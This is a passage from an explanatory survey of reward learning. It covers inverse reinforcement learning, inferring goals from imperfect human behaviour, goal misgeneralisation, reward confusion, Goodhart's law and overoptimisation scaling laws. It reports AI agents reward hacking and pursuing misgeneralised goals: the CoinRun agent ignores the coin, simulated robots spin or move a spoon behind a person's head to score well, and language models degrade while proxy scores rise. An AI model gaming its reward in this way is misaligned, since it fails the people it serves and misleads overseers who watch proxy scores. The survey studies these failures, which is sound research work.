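Small changes can matter this much because potentials can be as large as we like. If the middle state has a potential of −100, going through the door earns −90 and the next step earns 101, so the route is still worth 0.9. But if the door starts to stick one time in 100, the robot occasionally receives the −90 again, and the value of the route drops to about −0.01. The robot will then take the detour, although the route through the door is still worth about 0.90 under the true reward.

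If the discount changes, even the potential of 5 is enough to make the robot choose the detour. When the robot plans with a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the learned reward gives the door a value of 4.5 − 0.99 × 4 = 0.54 and the detour a value of 0.55. The door's true value is 0.99.

These are worst cases, and nothing in particular would lead an algorithm to pick a potential of −100. They show that observed behaviour alone can't guarantee a safe transfer, but not how often a learned reward will fail.

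Comparisons of short clips can reveal potentials that behaviour does not. In one clip, for example, the agent goes through the door, and in another it stands still. Someone judging by the original reward should choose each clip half the time, since neither earns anything, while someone judging by the shaped reward should choose the door 99% of the time. But the first person may well choose the door too, because it brings the agent closer to the real reward, much as people gave credit for progress in *Enduro*. A reward model that treats such choices as comparisons of the reward earned within each clip will learn to reward going through doors. Comparing complete attempts from the same starting state avoids that mistake, but the potentials then cancel again, so the comparisons can't reveal them.

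### When the goal is known but the beliefs aren't

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the agent's actions also depend on its beliefs about how the world works, and that its past behaviour only partly reveals those beliefs.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well, and it has learned exactly how the treatments work on its usual patients, of whom A helps 60% and B helps 40%. The hospital now wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of the usual patients have naturally.

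For that 40%, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure.

| Treatment | Patients it helps among the 40% | Patients it might help once everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | All | 40–100% |
| B | Half | 20–80% |

Compared with B, treatment A could therefore help anywhere from 40 percentage points fewer patients to 80 points more. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models of the patients that fit all the evidence. In one, A helps 80% of patients taking the drug and B helps 20%. In the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The AI may have learned either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

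The evidence narrows the range, which would otherwise run from 100 points worse to 100 points better. In other cases it settles the choice. If 90% of patients had the new blood pressure naturally and the treatments worked on them in the same proportions, A would help at least 90% of all patients and B at most 55%, so any AI that understood its usual patients would choose A.

Observers learn more if they have also seen the AI work where some of the change has already happened. For a drug that alters both blood pressure and heart rate, they might watch the AI work with patients for whom only one of the two is fixed. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know only that blood pressure will change in some way, they can't rule out any decision.

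The calculation so far assumes that the AI's goal is known. If the AI instead has its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure for at least 90% of the patients the official measure counts as healthy, the range widens to between 64 points worse and 82 points better. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the evidence does not narrow the range at all.

### Watching in other worlds

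The robot could learn a lot from watching its owner try the locked door once and then take the detour. With a potential of 5 on the middle state, she would have kept pushing. Pushing forever would earn her nine times the potential, so if she always chooses the best option, the detour rules out any potential on that state above about 0.06. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the exact frequency of her detours rules out negative potentials too.

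*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two worlds can be enough to determine a person's reward, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different results in them. Those proofs assume that her reward is the same in both worlds and that the robot knows her exact policy in each, which takes unlimited data. She also has to know how each world works. If she keeps pushing a door because she hasn't realised it is locked, the robot may conclude that pushing it is her goal.

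A second person can serve the same purpose if he has the same goal as the owner but differs from her in foresight or ability, and the robot knows how he differs. If he had the same discount and abilities too, he would behave as she does, and watching him would only add more of the same data. Suppose he looks further ahead, with a discount of 0.99. If the middle state had a potential of 5, he would take the detour, because it would be worth 0.55 to him and the door only 0.54. If he goes through the door, the robot can discard that potential.

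### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take people's time, so it helps to collect them in worlds where they will be informative. Villin and colleagues give a learner a list of worlds, such as different layouts of a maze, and let it ask an expert for demonstrations in any of them. For each world, the learner estimates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly. If she would behave the same way under both rewards, her demonstrations in that world can't distinguish them. The learner then picks the world that reveals most about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

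These estimates depend on the reward the learner is still trying to find, so the learner starts by going through all the worlds in turn. Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the worst shortfall in any listed world shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. Some error may remain in worlds outside the list, because the demonstrations can't reveal a preference that doesn't affect behaviour in any listed world.

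The method was tested on 100 random mazes with 49 squares each. Without the warm-up, it needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the warm-up, which the guarantee covers, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without it.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that she had no preference among the ordinary squares.

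In another test, the learner could choose from ten randomly generated worlds. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the learner's worst shortfall across 1,000 new worlds. The table gives averages over 20 runs, and lower is better.

| Method | Ten worlds, all about equally different | Ten worlds, some alike and some very different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen worlds, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
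| IRL, chosen worlds after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each world in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In this test, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from a single world did worse than copying the expert. An inferred goal carried over to new situations better than copied behaviour only when the learner had seen several worlds. Choosing the worlds carefully made a large difference only when some of them were nearly redundant.

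The experts in these tests were simulated and followed the learner's formula exactly. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are, and that the environment is easy to change. A driving simulator can easily change the weather, but few people would let a robot rebuild their kitchen to study how they respond.

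### What the robot assumes beforehand

If the robot can't watch anyone in another world, it has to rely on assumptions. Economists often fix the reward for one action in each state. Magnac and Thesmar proved, according to Kang, that this determines all the other rewards, provided that the analyst knows the person's policy, how much she discounts future rewards and how the world works. But if the analyst assumes that the step on from the middle state earns 0 when it really earns 1, he must infer that going through the door earns 0.9 to fit the agent's behaviour. The robot will again prefer pushing the locked door, this time for a total reward of 9.

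A robot can also start with a belief about which goals are likely. The original reward in the door example has one bonus on the route through the door, while the shaped one has a large bonus followed by a large penalty. A robot that expects simple goals might consider the original ten times as likely as the shaped one. Since both predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule leaves the odds at ten to one whether the robot watches for one evening or 10,000.

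Skalse and Abate show that if the designer restricts the algorithm to a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95% probability, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability overall. In some sets, shaping isn't a problem. For instance, two reward functions that each reward just one step between states can't differ by shaping. However, an owner who wants the table clear, the plates clean and the leftovers saved doesn't have a goal of that kind. If the robot wrongly assumes that she does, it may never discover the mistake by watching her in the same kitchen.

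## What if the people observed make mistakes?

Suppose the household robot sees its owner take a second slice of cake. This suggests that she likes cake, but she might be on a diet and already regretting it, or she might have mistaken a walnut cake for the carrot cake she loves. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns wants into actions, and the robot sees only the behaviour.

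In most cases so far, the person has followed the Boltzmann-rational rule, and the designers have built that rule into the robot. Under the rule, people make mistakes at random, and serious mistakes are less common. But real mistakes follow patterns, and a robot whose model leaves out those patterns can mistake a habit for a goal.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour. It includes her skill, her habits and her biases. If R is her reward function and p is her planner, her policy is

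π = p(R)

The robot has to infer the pair (p, R) from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the robot knows her whole policy, so it could predict everything she will do. Even then, many pairs fit π, including these three.

| Reading of the second slice | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A rational cake-lover | 1 for taking it, 0 for refusing | Picks the action with the highest reward |
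| A perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 for taking it, 0 for refusing | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Someone with no goal at all | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and takes the cake |

A planner that ignores the reward will produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any goal. Watching her in other situations helped with the locked door, but it doesn't help here, because someone who hates cake and always picks the worst option will take cake in every kitchen.

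This ignorance could lead the robot to serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, the robot can't rule out that this one is hers.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By this measure, the absurd readings are among the simplest.

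A short program can generate the owner's whole policy from any pair that fits, by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd pair consists of that description plus a brief instruction such as "pick the highest". If her policy takes a million bits to describe and the instruction takes 100, the absurd pair takes about 1,000,100 bits, and no sensible pair can be much shorter.

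The sensible reading also has a close rival. Suppose she likes cake, cares more about her health, and gives in to temptation in a particular way. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse them all back before it starts, the new reward function and planner predict exactly the same behaviour, including when she gives in to temptation. Together they take only slightly longer to describe. A robot that served the new reward function would work against everything she wants.

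These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra steps briefly. Somebody could invent a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest possible description, but choosing a language for that purpose would be cheating, even though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones. If the robot halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit, a sensible pair that is 20 bits longer than an absurd one is about a million times less likely under the prior. They point out that a sensible account must specify each bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

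This part of the argument is less secure. The effect of the digits is part of people's behaviour, so any description of that behaviour has to include it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that dividing behaviour into goals and errors requires further information, because people from different cultures, and even the same person on different days, divide it differently. But if a person's brain contains something like goals and a planning process, the shortest description of their behaviour may include them. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible one, so they would be no shorter. Even so, the robot would have no good reason to prefer the sensible pair to its mirror image.

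### Is inference hopeless, then?

The theorem applies to people too, yet they constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Their proof shows that a machine can't infer goals from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but a machine could start with some of the assumptions people use.

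The robot can rule out some readings with a weak assumption, that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the perfectly irrational cake-hater and the person with no goal. It also excludes the sensible reading with its reward function negated, because anyone who does better than chance by one reward function does worse than chance by its negative. It doesn't exclude the perfectly rational cake-lover. On that reading, the owner wanted everything she did, including dropping a plate.

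The robot needs some knowledge of human psychology to recognise the dropped plate as a mistake. If it knows that people eat more than they planned when food is in front of them, it should treat the second slice as weaker evidence of her goals. Psychologists have catalogued many such biases, but anyone who calls something a bias is assuming a view about what a rational person would do. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

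The owner can also tell the robot that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake. But speech is behaviour too, so in principle a planner with no goal could say this just as easily as it could take the slice. To learn from her words, the robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is reasonable most of the time, but she may be saying it only because her sister is on a diet.

The robot could also learn what kinds of mistakes she makes from tasks where her goal is already known. For example, it could watch her look for the exit of a maze, train a model of how she goes wrong, and use that model to interpret her behaviour in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate credit Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan with pioneering this approach in 2019, and report that the four ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also relies on her making the same kinds of mistakes with cake as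 in mazes.

### Unlimited data and the "easy" problem

Paul Christiano separated the problem of mistakes from the problem of limited data. His *easy goal inference problem* assumes a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The task is to find, from this table, any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This is easier than the real problem, in which data and computing power are limited, but Christiano considered even this version wide open.

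More data wouldn't help here, because it usually helps by making predictions more accurate, and the predictions are already perfect. Suppose the table shows that the owner will load the dishwasher with the bowls facing up, so they fill with dirty water. A robot with this table can copy her exactly. To do better than her, it has to know that loading the bowls this way is a mistake and that using a separate rack for her grandmother's glasses is not, and the table doesn't label either one. The model of her errors determines which parts of her behaviour the robot should keep and which it should improve on.

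In narrow tasks, simple assumptions about error can be good enough. Most drivers who miss a turning didn't mean to, and a robot can work that out from where they were heading. Christiano doubted such assumptions would be enough for designing a city or running a company, where even experts argue about what counts as a mistake. He thought a full model of human error would probably be no easier to write down than a full model of human behaviour.

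One response is to model people as planners with limited time and memory. If someone is offered £1,000 to say whether a 200-digit number is prime, and gets it wrong, assuming that she chooses perfectly would force us to infer that she didn't want the money. Allowing for her limits lets us infer instead that the question was too hard. This approach handles mistakes that come from difficulty, but not mistakes in easy choices, such as taking a second slice of cake.

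Another response is that a robot may not need a complete list of the errors people make. It could avoid most serious harm by understanding the few limitations that would lead a person to approve something disastrous, such as not knowing what a plan would do. With only that knowledge, it could avoid destroying the city she lives in, though it couldn't design her ideal one.

### What the person knew and what she was planning

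Some apparent mistakes are sensible actions by someone who has different information from the observer. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that she knew it was closed, he will infer that she wanted a walk. He can also misread her actions when she knows more than he does. If he hasn't heard about a burst pipe on the main road, her detour looks irrational to him.

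Some behaviour has several possible explanations. A person who takes a drug that is known not to work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side-effects. Forgetting can also mislead a program that learns from behaviour. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, the program may infer that she enjoys resetting them.

Long-term plans are hard to recognise because most data covers short periods. Internet companies have brief records of many people, and even their long records mostly cover what people do online. A company might see a student read course notes every night but never see her pass the exam or start the job she was studying for.

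A model can predict someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but may drop below 99% if it gets a few details of her plan wrong. An algorithm that selects for accuracy will then choose the model that has her goal completely wrong. Finer details of her behaviour, such as whether she skips work that doesn't contribute to the goal, might distinguish the two models, but only if somebody recorded them.

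They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A standard model assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and a rational person would do the task straight away or not at all. After six days of waiting, this model assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than the effort it would take. When she did finish, the model attributed the whole record to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

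### Temptation on the way to lunch

The second model used *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard account of temptation. It divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 she takes the $100 instead. With the ordinary discount factor γ, her preference would never reverse, because adding the same delay to both rewards shrinks them in the same proportion.

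In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built this into an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their main example, someone sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Suppose k = 1, the shop is five steps from her starting point, and the café is three steps past the shop. At the start, she values doughnuts worth D at D/6 and a café meal worth C at C/9. One step from the shop, she values them at D/2 and C/5. If she didn't foresee the temptation, her walk makes sense only if C is between 1.5 and 2.5 times D. The algorithm can therefore infer that she prefers the café, although she ate the doughnuts.

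Another person takes a longer route to the same café. She may have avoided the doughnut shop because she foresaw the temptation. But her route also passes a closed noodle shop, so perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw one of the two walks, knew that the walker had accurate information, and had seen her choose the café before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another experiment, people knew nothing about the walker and wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the algorithm's top three, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

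In the last experiment, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of the 50 people asked, 54% thought she preferred the café, give or take 7 points. That is compatible with an even split, so it mainly shows that people don't simply count choices. The walker was a drawing with no preferences to check against, so agreement with human judges doesn't prove an inference right. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than people's guesses.

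Some mistakes disappear with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a demonstrator who was still learning her way around a small grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the right one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed she already knew the grid gave it a probability barely above 4%. An observer who knew she was learning did much better, usually even when he was wrong about the details of her learning method. When her method was halfway between the two extremes tested, he gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of his wrong guesses about that method.

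Someone who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. An expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Every model of human error will be wrong somewhere, so it matters how inaccurate a model can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out this limit for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

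If the robot assumes that people always choose the best option, any kind of mistake they make can mislead it. The Boltzmann-rational rule tolerates more mistakes. If the robot only needs to find the best policy, the owner's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and the best one more often than any other. Suppose she washes the plates on 60% of evenings, leaves them on the table on 30% and stacks them by the sink on 10%. She would rather stack them than leave them, but she tends to fall asleep on the sofa. The robot will still correctly infer that washing is best.

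The robot will also wrongly infer that she prefers leaving the plates to stacking them, which matters if it can't wash them. It can still get the whole ranking right if it is wrong only about β, which measures how reliably she chooses. Likewise, with an entropy-regularised model, it can be wrong about the weight on variety. If someone gives in to temptation most of the time, like a person who smokes every day and wishes she could stop, the robot will be wrong even about which policy is best.

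None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the owner is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and some benefit 100 steps away. If her discount factor is 0.99, the benefit is worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to her when it arrives. A robot that assumes her discount factor is 0.98 infers that it is worth 7.5. When the same benefit is only ten steps away, the robot will give up as much as 6.2 of her immediate reward to get it, though she would give up only 2.5. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary a good deal, so an error of this size is easy to make.

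The 2023 results required the robot to get the best policy or the ranking exactly right, and Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount would give roughly the right answer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that however small the error in the discount or the dynamics, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

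A learned reward can fail here for the same reason it fails in a changed world. It can contain huge terms that cancel only if the robot's assumptions are exactly right. For example, adding 1,000 to the reward for a safe trip with the plates and subtracting 9,000 for a dropped stack changes nothing on average if the owner drops the stack 10% of the time, as the robot believes. If she really drops it 11% of the time, the extra terms average −100 a trip and outweigh the rest of the reward. Potential shaping with the discount adds terms of this kind.

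Small errors in the observed behaviour can have the same effect. Under the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, someone who prefers washing to stacking by 0.01 washes 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference washes 49.75% of the time. If the observed rate is off by half a percentage point, the robot can get the preference backwards. The mistake does little harm here, since the person hardly cares which task she does, but it explains why such errors rule out any guarantee that the robot will rank the options correctly.

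These are again worst cases, and experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that in 2021 Chan and colleagues tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

### What if there is no fixed preference to find?

All of this assumes that the owner has a reward function and pursues it imperfectly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption, arguing that a single scale of preferences can't represent what people value. Someone may care about honesty and kindness without having any exchange rate between them, and when the two conflict, she has to work out what to do. On this view, she partly forms her preference by making the choice that the robot is trying to explain.

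The experiment with social security numbers supports Armstrong and Mindermann. If a meaningless number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, it is hard to say which price reflects their real preference and which is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite further evidence, from 1983, that people's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

However, people whose preferences about the price of chocolate are unstable may still have stable preferences about other things. The owner is unlikely to want her plates smashed, whatever order the questions come in. A robot could act on the preferences that stay the same however she is asked, and leave other decisions to her. But it would then be less useful in the cases where she most wants advice.

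A more ambitious reply is to aim for what she would want after thinking it over with better information. The robot then needs a way to help her think, but it doesn't have to assume she has a hidden ranking. But if the order of a few survey questions can change her answers, she might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which the robot presents its arguments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards agreed on by the people affected and suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. We hold human professionals to similar standards. A good waiter knows, without a theory of his customer's true utility function, to offer the dessert menu once and not to press more dessert on someone who has mentioned her diet. But he still has to notice when she wants the bill, so a robot in his job would have to infer some goals from behaviour, even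 though people's behaviour includes mistakes.

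## Does a learned goal hold up in new situations and under strong optimisation?

A robot could infer a goal that fits everything its owner has done, allowing for her mistakes, and still do the wrong thing in a new situation. Suppose she always clears the table in the evening and then switches off the kitchen light. In the robot's recordings, the table is clear whenever the light is off, so the robot may learn to aim for the light being off. Nobody will notice until summer, when she eats by daylight and the robot leaves the plates on the table because the light is already off. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

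Another failure can happen even if the learned reward is right about almost every evening. A robot that tries thousands of ways to clear the table will find the few that its reward scores far too highly, such as the tablecloth that fooled the success classifier. Researchers call such tricks *reward hacking*. They call it *overoptimisation* when optimising harder for a learned reward makes the results worse by the true goal. The two failures often occur together, because a machine that searches hard for high scores tends to end up in situations its training didn't cover.

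### Happiness and smiling faces

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more powerful machines as the basis of their values, so that they earned reward when people were happy.

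Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a powerful enough machine could earn this reward by filling space with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a very poor recogniser, since anyone can tell a tiny drawing from a happy person. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that many concepts fit the same training examples, so designers can't assume the machine will learn the one they have in mind.

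Hibbard's reply deals with the drawings, because a designer could add them to the training set as examples of what doesn't count. But a recogniser that rejects drawings would still accept real people whom a drug kept smiling. If the designer added pictures of unhappy people smiling politely, the recogniser might learn to detect creases around the eyes. A more intelligent machine might correctly infer that the people were miserable, but the recogniser would still reward it for their faces.

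### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this kind of mistake in the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

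The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. So even if a robot inferred its owner's reward function perfectly, training it on that reward could still lead it to pursue something else.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of skill, where an agent might repeatedly run into an enemy. They consider misdirected skill more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause far worse outcomes than a clumsy one.

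It isn't always clear which goal the agent should have learned. In one maze, the researchers trained the agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

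The coin had some influence on the CoinRun agent, which missed it less often than an agent would have if the coin had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail the task

A learned reward can also depend on the wrong property. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*. It is the reward-learning counterpart of the causal confusion that led a driving model trained by imitation to wait for the brake light.

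In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested for it on three simulated robot tasks. They fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons that a program made using the true reward. Then they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
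|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On the reaching task, the failing robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward gave it 45.0 points and gave the successful robot 3.4. Training had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, so the robots hadn't simply failed to learn.

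The feeding task shows how such a reward can pass the test. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in either direction, but the learned reward rose whenever x decreased. In nearly every recording, the spoon stayed in front of the face, where the two rewards rank movements in the same order. But the learned reward scores a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth (x = −20) above one in the mouth (x = 0), so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

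The test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training ones, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. Some of Tien and colleagues' reward models were over 99% accurate and still produced robots that performed badly. For the reaching task, removing measurements unrelated to the goal, such as joint speed, greatly improved the results, but a designer can only do that if she already knows which measurements matter.

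### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant later divided the law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team picked by height, and the same example can illustrate the other three.

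| Form | What goes wrong | Picking players by height |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are only partly correlated | The tallest candidate probably isn't the best player |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Exceptional height can come with illnesses that make running hard |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Thick soles make a player taller but no better |
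| Adversarial | Somebody games the measure | Candidates who know the rule lie about their height |

The regressional form is fairly mild. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Answers that score 4 will then have an average true quality of 2. The score overstates their quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so this form alone can't explain why results would get worse.

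El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strongly optimising a measure depends on how often the measure is very badly wrong. For example, suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but gives the remaining one an enormous score, although its quality is only average. A program writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With ten answers to choose from, its choice is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer. This advantage rises to 2.3 with 100 answers, then falls to 1.2 with 1,000 and to practically zero with 10,000, when the program almost always picks an overrated answer.

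El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart's law" for cases like this one, where extra optimisation is useless, and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it does harm. Extra optimisation would do harm in this example if the answers that fool the reward model were worse than average.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people so that they had a true score they could easily check. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

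As a measure of how hard they had optimised, they used the *KL divergence* from the starting policy. This is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the answers that the trained model gives, which is also what the penalty in InstructGPT's training limits. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Take a = 1 and b = 0.3 as an illustration. The true score is 2.6 at d = 5 and peaks at 3.1 near d = 10. It falls to 2.0 at d = 20 and is back to zero near d = 28, where the model is no better than before the training. Meanwhile, the score from the learned reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady improvement.

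When a program picks the best of n answers instead of using reinforcement learning, the curve follows a slightly different formula, d(a − b·d). Gao and colleagues worked it out from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

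### What later work has changed

Methods that train without a separate reward model follow the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge DPO and similar methods, and found that the formula fitted them too. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

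√min(ln M, K)

When the number of comparisons, M, is small, ln M is the smaller number, so letting the model move further from its starting point brings no benefit. The sensible limit on the divergence therefore grows with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and learned reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gains, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly. They haven't yet tested the rule with human judges or with full reinforcement learning,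 which involves much more divergence than picking the best answer.

A limit on divergence that suits one model may not suit another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one training method caused severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without immediately collapsing.

### Mistaking progress for the goal

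These experiments used judges whose choices matched the scores the reward model was meant to learn. People also look ahead when they compare clips, as in the locked door example, but the standard method assumes they count only the reward earned in each clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues in which people's choices depended more on how good the decisions in a clip were than on the reward earned during it.

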